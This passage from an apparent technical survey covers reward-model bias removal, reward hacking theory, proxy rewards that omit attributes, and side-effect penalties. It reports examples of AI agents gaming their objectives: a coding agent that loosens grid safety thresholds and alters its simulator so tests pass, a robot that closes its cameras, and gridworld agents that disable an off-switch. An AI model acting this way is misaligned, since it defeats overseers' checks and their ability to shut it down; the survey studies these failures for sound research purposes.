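- Different expected ratings produce distinguishable distributions of ratings, as they do with normally distributed noise.
- No weighted sum of the factors is always zero, except the one with all weights zero.
- The annotators' weights vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, which requires at least that many annotators.
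- Among annotators who care about the same factors, the weights vary so freely that a random annotator almost never gives a particular combination of those factors a total weight of exactly zero.

The learner must also assume no more factors per annotator, and no more shared factors, than there really are.

Two more conditions must hold for the shared factors to be the ones the designer wants. Every annotator must care about every factor in x, and no spurious factor may influence all of them. Correct arithmetic is no longer a shared factor if one annotator in a hundred never checks it, and the method keeps length if all the annotators like long answers. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimous bias is indistinguishable from a genuine preference, just as we can't tell that the lane is incidental by watching drivers who all keep left.

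The theorem also uses numerical ratings from each annotator, but preference datasets usually record only choices. The paper's experiments test only the method with a known marker.

### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model called CausalRM that needs neither a marker nor separate data for each annotator. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and an encoder converts this into a list of 128 numbers that stands for x and a list of 512 that stands for b. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in x.

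During training, a decoder reconstructs the original list from x and b, and penalties limit the information in each. A second predictor, the adversarial head, learns to predict people's choices from b, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

CausalRM's adversarial head removes information about the reward from b, the features that the reward does not use, whereas domain confusion cleans the features that the reward does use. Nothing in CausalRM's objective specifically keeps length out of x, the features that its reward uses. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps to predict people's choices, so the adversarial head pushes it out of b. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct the original list, which favours storing it in x. Only the limit on information in x discourages this, and that limit applies to useful features too.

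Yang and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem, which assumes several environments that differ only in the background and share the same relationship between x and the reward. The learned features must have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward, and x must contain only what is needed to predict it. The theorem allows quality to be correlated with length within an environment, provided quality has the same distribution in every environment.

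CausalRM's theorem makes the same problematic assumption as Ng and colleagues' Theorem 1, with environments in place of marker values, although requiring the features to predict the reward excludes the sign-flipping encoder. A bigger problem is that CausalRM trains on a single preference dataset without environment labels, and no part of its objective makes the distributions equal across environments. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the models in the experiments.

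Those models performed well. The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and with InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in a single, unsplit representation. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward.

| Test | Standard | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, familiar datasets | 67.9 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Maths, new datasets | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
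| Dialogue, familiar datasets | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue with a misleading phrase, familiar datasets | 59.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue with a misleading phrase, new datasets | 53.9 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Reward falls when a correct final answer becomes wrong | 65.0 | 29.1 | 86.1 |
| Reward rises when a wrong final answer becomes correct | 63.7 | 27.6 | 86.6 |

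To test the effect of a misleading phrase, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer predicted which answer was better. On the familiar datasets, this lowered the standard model's score by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. But on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, the standard model scored higher, with 60.2% to CausalRM's 58.4%.

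In the last two rows, the researchers changed only the final answer to a maths problem. InfoRM's reward usually failed to move in the right direction, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs was only about two points below the standard model's. A language model trained on InfoRM's reward then got 48.0% of the familiar problems right, down from 66.9% before this training, and often left out the final answer. Training on CausalRM's reward instead raised the score to 74.0%. A reward model can therefore lose much of its sensitivity to correctness while its average accuracy falls only slightly.

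Yang and colleagues also grouped preferred maths answers by length and compared the average reward in each group. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, a method designed to remove the effect of length. This is encouraging, but the groups contain answers to different problems. Their averages include the prompt term c(q), which the training data does not determine, so they could be similar despite a length effect or differ without one. Comparing short and long answers to the same problem would avoid this.

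### From rewarding length to penalising it

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind for five reward models. For each question in a set of school maths questions, they generated a correct answer, a wrong answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the wordy ones 477. A reward model that gives higher scores for correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether it sees the original or the wordy version.

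An older model did little better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models instead chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce a bias towards short ones.

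They reduced both biases without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers, took the difference between the averages and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed the component along p from the activations h of every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. In another test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each maths question and the reward model picked one. After the correction, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007 among answers to the same question, while the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. So removing most of a reward model's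 dependence on length can leave its accuracy almost unchanged, at least where length has little to do with correctness.

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly, they preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreeing with a correct user is part of giving a correct answer, so the models' activations may not represent agreement and correctness separately.

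### The training pairs behind a side effect

Wang and colleagues removed length and style bias by reweighting the training examples. They tested the results on RM-Bench, where every correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the incorrect answer does on the Hard split, and the styles match on the Normal split. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three splits if the versions of each answer differed only in style.

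Their method, called patterning, estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on each split. It then finds the smallest change in these weights that should, to a first approximation, produce a chosen change in the losses. The researchers aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard and Normal, calculated weights for 74,508 preference pairs, and retrained a model with 9 billion parameters.

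Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed. Some loss on Easy is intended, because style had inflated the original score. In the chat category, accuracy was almost equal on Easy and Hard, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but higher on Normal, at 74.3%. Style may therefore still have influenced individual comparisons without consistently favouring either the plainer or the more elaborate answer.

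The worst side effect was on requests that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, where the correct response helps and the incorrect one refuses. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy, from 96.3% to 52.2%. It also fell by 16.8 points on Normal, where the styles match, so the loss of a style shortcut cannot explain all of the drop.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights that patterning assigns to every training pair. They found 2,112 pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which people had rejected a refusal in favour of a helpful answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, which the researchers implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so the model was trained to prefer the refusal.

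They then reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained. The fall on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points and the fall on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5, while Hard still improved by 14.6 points. The model had learned from these pairs not to refuse unnecessarily, but also to associate longer answers with higher rewards, so reducing their weight weakened both effects.

The researchers also tried a more detailed target, with separate losses for each split in five categories. This limited the fall on Easy in the affected category to 1.7 points. But overall accuracy on Hard improved less, by 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. RM-Bench supplied both the training target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

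### Suppressing formatting inside the model

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model's internal activations while it scored answers, without retraining it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, identified the 10 features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, and set those features to zero.

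Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on Hard by an average of 7.3 points but lowered it by 5.1 on Easy and about 1 on Normal. The researchers also tried a cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. The table shows results for one of their models and for patterning.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
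| Patterning, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 |
| Sun and colleagues: original | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Crude subtraction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

Crude subtraction scored by far the highest on Hard, but its score on Easy shows that it reversed the bias, so that elaborate formatting counted heavily against an answer. Its score on Normal, close to the 50% expected from guessing, shows that the model had also lost most of its ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues attribute this to activations that mix information about format and content.

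SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas the measurements for patterning took about 2,000 hours of processor time on recent AI chips. SteerRM mainly targets formatting, while the patterning weights for the three-loss target were related mainly to length. Among training pairs with answers of similar length, those weights had almost no correlation with formatting. Patterning can use any loss that a benchmark measures, so it doesn't need pairs of answers constructed to isolate the unwanted feature. But as the refusals showed, it may remove something that the benchmark's broad averages do not protect.

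### What to hold fixed in a test

Fein and colleagues require that length not change the reward when correctness is fixed, and in particular that extra words not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. The average reward can still rise with length if longer answers are correct more often.

The prompt has to stay fixed too, because the term c(q) is unidentified. Holding correctness fixed may not be enough. A correct explanation can be more useful than a correct one-line answer, so preferring the explanation isn't necessarily a length bias. A test for length alone should use a longer version that adds words but no information, and someone should check that the rewriting introduced no errors.

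A reward that gives every answer the same score would pass this test perfectly, so a second test must change correctness while holding length and style fixed. Yang and colleagues did this by editing only the final answer, and InfoRM's failure was clear in that test.

The same approach works for qualities other than correctness. To test for unnecessary refusals, a tester could write a short helpful answer, a long helpful answer, a short refusal and a long refusal to the same harmless request. The two helpful answers should get about the same reward if they contain the same information, and both should score higher than either refusal. Comparing only a long helpful answer with a short refusal cannot show whether a difference in reward comes from the help or the length.

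## What happens when the agent can change the features its reward ignores?

A language model does not control its prompts, so dropping a prompt-only term from its reward does no harm. But a robot crossing a room may well change the things its reward ignores. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far side. Two routes take six steps each, and on one the robot knocks over a vase. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both routes return 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the reward does not separate them. If the route that avoids the vase takes eight steps instead, it returns only 0.43, and the reward favours breaking the vase.

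The designer could subtract reward whenever the robot steps on the vase's square. That reward is still invariant, because it depends only on the robot's position, but it stops working when somebody moves the vase. The background-blind imitator described earlier doesn't protect the vase either, because it shows only that the robot gains nothing by looking at the vase, and this gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

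### When a proxy reverses the true ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used for training a proxy. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count, so the two six-step routes don't make the rewards hackable. The six-step and eight-step routes do if the vase matters more than the time saved.

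Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designer leaves out the kitchen, the proxy reward for the three rooms is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy never reverses the order of two combinations, although it gives different rewards to some that are equally good. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

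Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that omitting features is safe if together they matter less than any single feature the reward keeps. This condition is not quite enough. Suppose the attic is worth 3, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1.5, and the designer omits the kitchen. The proxy scores the attic at 3 and the bedroom and kitchen together at 2, but their true values are 3 and 3.5. If the kept rooms retain their true values, an omission is safe exactly when the omitted rooms' total value is no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy totals. In this example the smallest gap is 1, so the kitchen, at 1.5, is worth too much to omit safely.

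### Why the condition is so strict for stochastic policies

The omission above is also safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Suppose it can instead clean a room with some probability. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a return of 0.5, and always cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy reverses their order.

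Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

This happens because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and the policies with the same return as it under a given reward lie on a flat surface through that point. If the proxy's surface and the true reward's surface are tilted differently, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in any direction the environment allows, so there is always a nearby policy that the two rewards rank in opposite orders relative to the original. The rewards can avoid this only if their surfaces coincide and their returns rise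 in the same direction. By linearity, they then rank all policies the same way, including distant ones.

An invariant reward therefore puts some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it is constant or leaves the original ranking unchanged. Dropping a term for the weather leaves the ranking unchanged, as shown earlier, but dropping a term for the vase changes it. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that rarely act at random, does not help, because both sets still allow small changes in probability.

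A proxy can be hackable even if training never finds the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, since it also counts cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters how its reward would rank one. They also cite experiments in which optimising hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

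*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes an alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. In that restatement, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The goal reward can fail this test too. If the reference policy always walks round the vase, the proxy and the true reward agree at every step of its route, so their correlation is perfect, but the policy that maximises the proxy breaks the vase. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out damage that the reference policy never causes.

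### Choosing from a finite list

More proxies can be unhackable if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that no longer distinguishes the tied policies but reverses no rankings.

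The proof needs a path that avoids constant rewards, but such a path doesn't always exist. With only two policies, for example, all returns are equal as soon as the two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one straight line.

Designers who drop a term usually hope for what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and changes nothing else. If the rooms are worth 4, 2 and 1, the proxy [4, 2, 0] is a simplification for a robot that either cleans each room or doesn't, because it ties only combinations that differ in the kitchen alone. The earlier proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable but not a simplification, because it prefers the attic to the kitchen when the two are equally valuable.

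Theorem 1 rules out all non-constant simplifications over the set of all stochastic policies. For a finite list of policies, whether a non-constant simplification exists depends on how many ties the true reward already has and in how many independent ways the tied policies differ.

The designer also can't freely choose which distinction to lose. In another of their examples, an agent moves between two rooms and decides at each step which to be in next. Suppose the true reward ranks its four deterministic policies, from worst to best, as always choosing room 0, staying put, always choosing room 1, and switching every time. A reward function can tie the worst two without otherwise changing the ranking, but none can do this for the middle two.

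An agent with a correct reward can still behave badly if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment, such as one in which vases don't break. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Theorem 1 for such models. On finite lists, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward do not guarantee a safe model.

### When the ignored features are a resource

Theorem 1 guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but does not show where optimisation will lead. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it must lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's model, a state consists of L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes.

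If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum (their Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. The designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table uses the paper's formulas with starting values chosen for this report, and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

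| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement were neglected. Later it does harm and leaves the system worse than it began, even though the proxy improves steadily throughout.

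Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

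Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and raising an attribute always takes at least a fixed amount of resources per unit.

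Omitting an attribute from the proxy is harmless if the attributes are perfect substitutes. If utility is s₁ + s₂ and the two can total at most 10, an agent maximizing a proxy that counts only s₁ will give up all of s₂, but utility stays at 10 once the agent is using all the resources.

### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy equals U with those attributes at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But the agent may have no gains left to make. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being start with 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already divided between revenue and engagement in the best way.

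The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each stage the designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and the other two at about 0.07. The designer should therefore begin with the original proxy. Halfway through, all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the designer should stop, and utility is at its maximum.

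This guarantee assumes that the agent reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so benefits the proxy, that it changes the world slowly compared with the designer's updates, and that it lets the designer change the proxy. Without the first assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

Neither remedy guarantees the best state in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them does. The designer repeatedly gives the agent the most and least sensitive attributes to trade against each other, and the agent holds the others fixed.

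In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a designer must put into a proxy that will never change. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. In an older example cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras.

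Their main theorem considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy. For its average true reward to reach a safety threshold T, the proxy must carry at least

[T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))] / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here q is the average true reward from optimising the best proxy that contains no information about the true reward or the environment, plus half a standard deviation. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which an agent could bring about any one particular outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the designer must rank many alternatives in case the preferred outcomes are unattainable.

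With T = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure, because a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes to describe. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as independent, so the bound is less informative about a reward model that generalises well.

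They also prove that limited optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful. However few bits the designer provides, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than acting without information, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. In the recommendation system, too, stopping halfway gives the best result.

### Penalising changes to the surroundings

A designer who cannot list everything that matters can penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

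r(s, a) − β · d(s′, baseline)

where s′ is the state after the action, d measures how far it is from a baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states, compared with the baseline.

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 states. All 20 are reachable while the vase is intact, but only 10 afterwards, so breaking it has a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. If walking round the vase costs 2, any β above 4 makes the careful route better. The penalty should still allow useful damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. If the omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs also removes access to half the states, β must be below 100. (This assumes that the robot pays each penalty once and that time does not affect reachability.)

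A simpler measure depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In a gridworld where every route to the goal required pushing a box irreversibly, this measure failed to stop the agent from pushing the box into a corner, from which it could not be retrieved. Relative reachability led the agent to push the box sideways instead.

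But relative reachability also becomes less sensitive to further damage as damage grows. If the states include every combination of broken and intact vases, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.999 for ten and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at what the agent could still achieve. They choose a set of auxiliary rewards and compute the best return Qᵢ available for each. The agent then receives

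R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase affects every auxiliary reward that involves intact vases, so the designer need not know which one matters. In their gridworlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough.

These penalties work because they make the reward depend on background features again. If the auxiliary rewards also ignored the vase, and the vase had no effect on how the retained features change, breaking it would leave every Qᵢ the same and add nothing to the penalty. A penalty computed from a representation that had filtered out the vase would not include the damage for the same reason.

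### Three baselines and what they confuse

Some changes would happen without the agent, and the baseline should include them so that they don't count as the agent's effects. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in two gridworlds with a conveyor belt. In one, a customer eats a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent should reach its goal without interfering. In the other, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off.

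| Baseline | Comparison state | Behaviours the penalty can fail to separate | Gridworld results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The beginning of the episode | The agent destroys the sushi; the agent lets the customer eat it | With relative reachability or AUP's measure, the agent takes the sushi off the belt |
| Inaction | The present, had the agent never acted | The agent never touches the vase; the agent rescues it, then puts it back to break | With most measures, the agent collects the reward and puts the vase back |
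| Stepwise inaction | The present, had the agent skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt; the agent puts it somewhere safe | Good behaviour in both worlds, once the penalty includes later effects |

The starting-state baseline counts the eaten sushi as damage, so it rewards the agent for stopping the customer from eating it. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, while agents that combined this baseline with either relative reachability or AUP's measure scored 0. The simplest measure avoided the problem only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant.

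With the inaction baseline, the agent keeps being penalized for saving the vase, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Breaking the vase ends the penalty. One version of the penalty avoided this by ignoring reversible changes, so the agent wasn't penalized for taking the vase off the belt.

The stepwise baseline penalises each action only at the step when the agent takes it. To catch delayed damage, the agent must predict what would happen if it did nothing after the action, and compare that with what would happen if it had skipped the action too. A vase it has just put on the belt would later break, but a vase left on a table would not.

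Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. With the stepwise baseline and looking nine steps ahead, it chose the best outcome in all five. But with the starting-state baseline, it stopped a pallet that was already moving towards a person, and with the inaction baseline, it put the vase back.

Their results also explain why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. In one world, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so an agent penalised only for losses disabled it. With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch under AUP, while Krakovna and colleagues found that it did not do so under any of their penalties.

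Even the stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty cannot distinguish an agent that spills the coffee from one that doesn't. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define an equivalent baseline for every task.

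### Setting the penalty and naming the targets

The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance, which requires knowing the true reward. With AUP, λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all its other options. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent operates, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the auxiliary returns with arbitrary scoring functions.

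In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) penalise side effects while the agent learns skills, before it has a task. Each skill has target variables, and its side effects are any other variables that differ between the skill's start and end. With this penalty, agents could reach three times as many states using the same number of skills in sequence. They also avoided side effects in later tasks whose goals included only some of the variables.

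This method needs a list of state variables that includes the vase, and it compares each skill's final state with its starting state. It would therefore penalise a skill that leaves the sushi on a conveyor belt alone if a customer eats it.

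## How can one bound or test the damage done by an invariant reward?

A reward that ignores red lights or vases can cause serious harm because these features matter a great deal. If the background affects the true reward only slightly, a short calculation can bound the damage an invariant reward causes.

### A limit from the largest error

Let R be the true reward and r an invariant one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε:

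|R((x, b), a) − r(x, a)| ≤ ε for every x, b and a

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, whose entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Replacing R with r therefore changes the return of any policy by at most

ε / (1 − γ)

Using r instead of the true reward changes each policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so r correctly ranks any two policies whose true returns differ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ). An agent that maximises r therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. If it lost more, r would rank the truly best policy above the agent's, so the agent would not be maximising r.

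With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns run from 0 to 100. If ε = 0.01, each return changes by at most 1, and the agent loses at most 2.

This is a special case of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an imperfect model of the environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example in which the change in return reaches its limit. The loss can also reach its limit, as in a low-stakes version of the traffic light example. Suppose obeying the light earns 0.52 per step and disobeying earns 0.50. A reward that ignores the light can give 0.51 for everything, so ε = 0.01. All drivers then earn the same return under this reward, and training may produce one who always disobeys, with a true return of 50 instead of 52.

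For each x and a, the best value for r(x, a) is halfway between the highest and lowest true rewards across all backgrounds. The smallest possible ε is half of the widest such range for any x and a. In the original traffic-light example, the true rewards are 0 and 1, so ε is 0.5 and the limit on the loss is the full range of rewards.

Subtracting harmless background terms first gives a tighter bound on the loss. In the umbrella example, the reward for going without an umbrella is −6 in the rain and 0 when it is dry, so ε is 3. After subtracting the weather term, the rewards in rain and dry weather are −4 and −2 for going without an umbrella, and −1 and −3 for carrying one. This reduces ε to 1, so the loss is at most 2 per day. The actual loss, from the averages given earlier, is 0.5.

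All of this assumes the agent trains in an environment with the right dynamics. A simulator that leaves out the background may also get the transitions slightly wrong, which can do much more damage. Suppose it sends 0.5% of the probability to the wrong next states at every step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the original simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's return at 50.5. Lobel and Parr's sharper version lowers that bound to 33.8. The bound on the loss from optimising is twice as large.

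### Why a small average error is not enough

The limit requires r to be accurate everywhere, but designers usually measure the average error on a set of examples. Suppose those examples come from a driver who always obeys the light. The true reward is then 1 on every step, so an invariant reward that is always 1 fits the data perfectly. It also gives 1 to a driver who crosses only on red, whose true reward is always 0.

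Including a few examples of bad behaviour barely helps. If the driver obeys on 99% of steps, the invariant reward with the smallest squared error is 0.99 for everything, and its average absolute error is about 0.02. An error of 0.02 everywhere would limit the agent's loss to 4 out of 100, but when 0.02 is only the average, the agent can lose all 100.

The average error gives a limit on the damage if the data covers what the agent will do. If a policy's share of steps at each state and action is never more than K times the share in the data, the error in its return is at most K times the average absolute error, divided by 1 − γ. The driver who crosses only on red spends half of all steps doing so, compared with 0.5% in the data when red and green are equally common. K is therefore 100, and the limit is about 198, which is too large to be useful on a scale of 100.

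Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem for language models in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. In their simplified example, a model usually gives a good answer but occasionally gives one of K bad ones (K is now the number of bad answers). The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the surrogate reward used for training adds a bonus for bad answers. They assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.

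Suppose bad answers have a total probability of 0.1% and the surrogate gives each one a reward of 1. Its mean squared error on the model's answers is only 0.004. After training with β = 10, however, about 96% of the answers are bad.

Labelling more of the model's usual answers is an inefficient remedy, because the model rarely produces the bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a designer who corrects the surrogate only on the answers that experts have labelled. If there are 100 equally likely bad answers, their theorem implies a 95% chance that more than 70% of the trained model's answers will be bad, even after 71,000 labels. They propose choosing which answers to label by "envelope sampling", which favours any answer that could become common after training on some reward close to the surrogate. About 1,540 labels chosen this way are enough to correct every bad answer with 95%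 probability.

The method also reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and flattering answers, whereas labelling the original model's outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the surrogate, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say designers typically cannot verify.

Another approach is to keep refitting the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the current policy's behaviour, and reports better results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

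Neither approach can repair a reward that must ignore the feature that matters. Expert labels would show that crossing on red is bad, but a reward that ignores the colour cannot reflect this. Refitting would give a reward of 1 for everything while the driver obeyed and 0 for everything once the driver started to disobey, so the reward would never favour obeying.

### Testing whether a suitable reward exists

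Before training, a designer can check whether any reward produces the desired ranking. Abel and colleagues show how to compute this for each kind of task described earlier.

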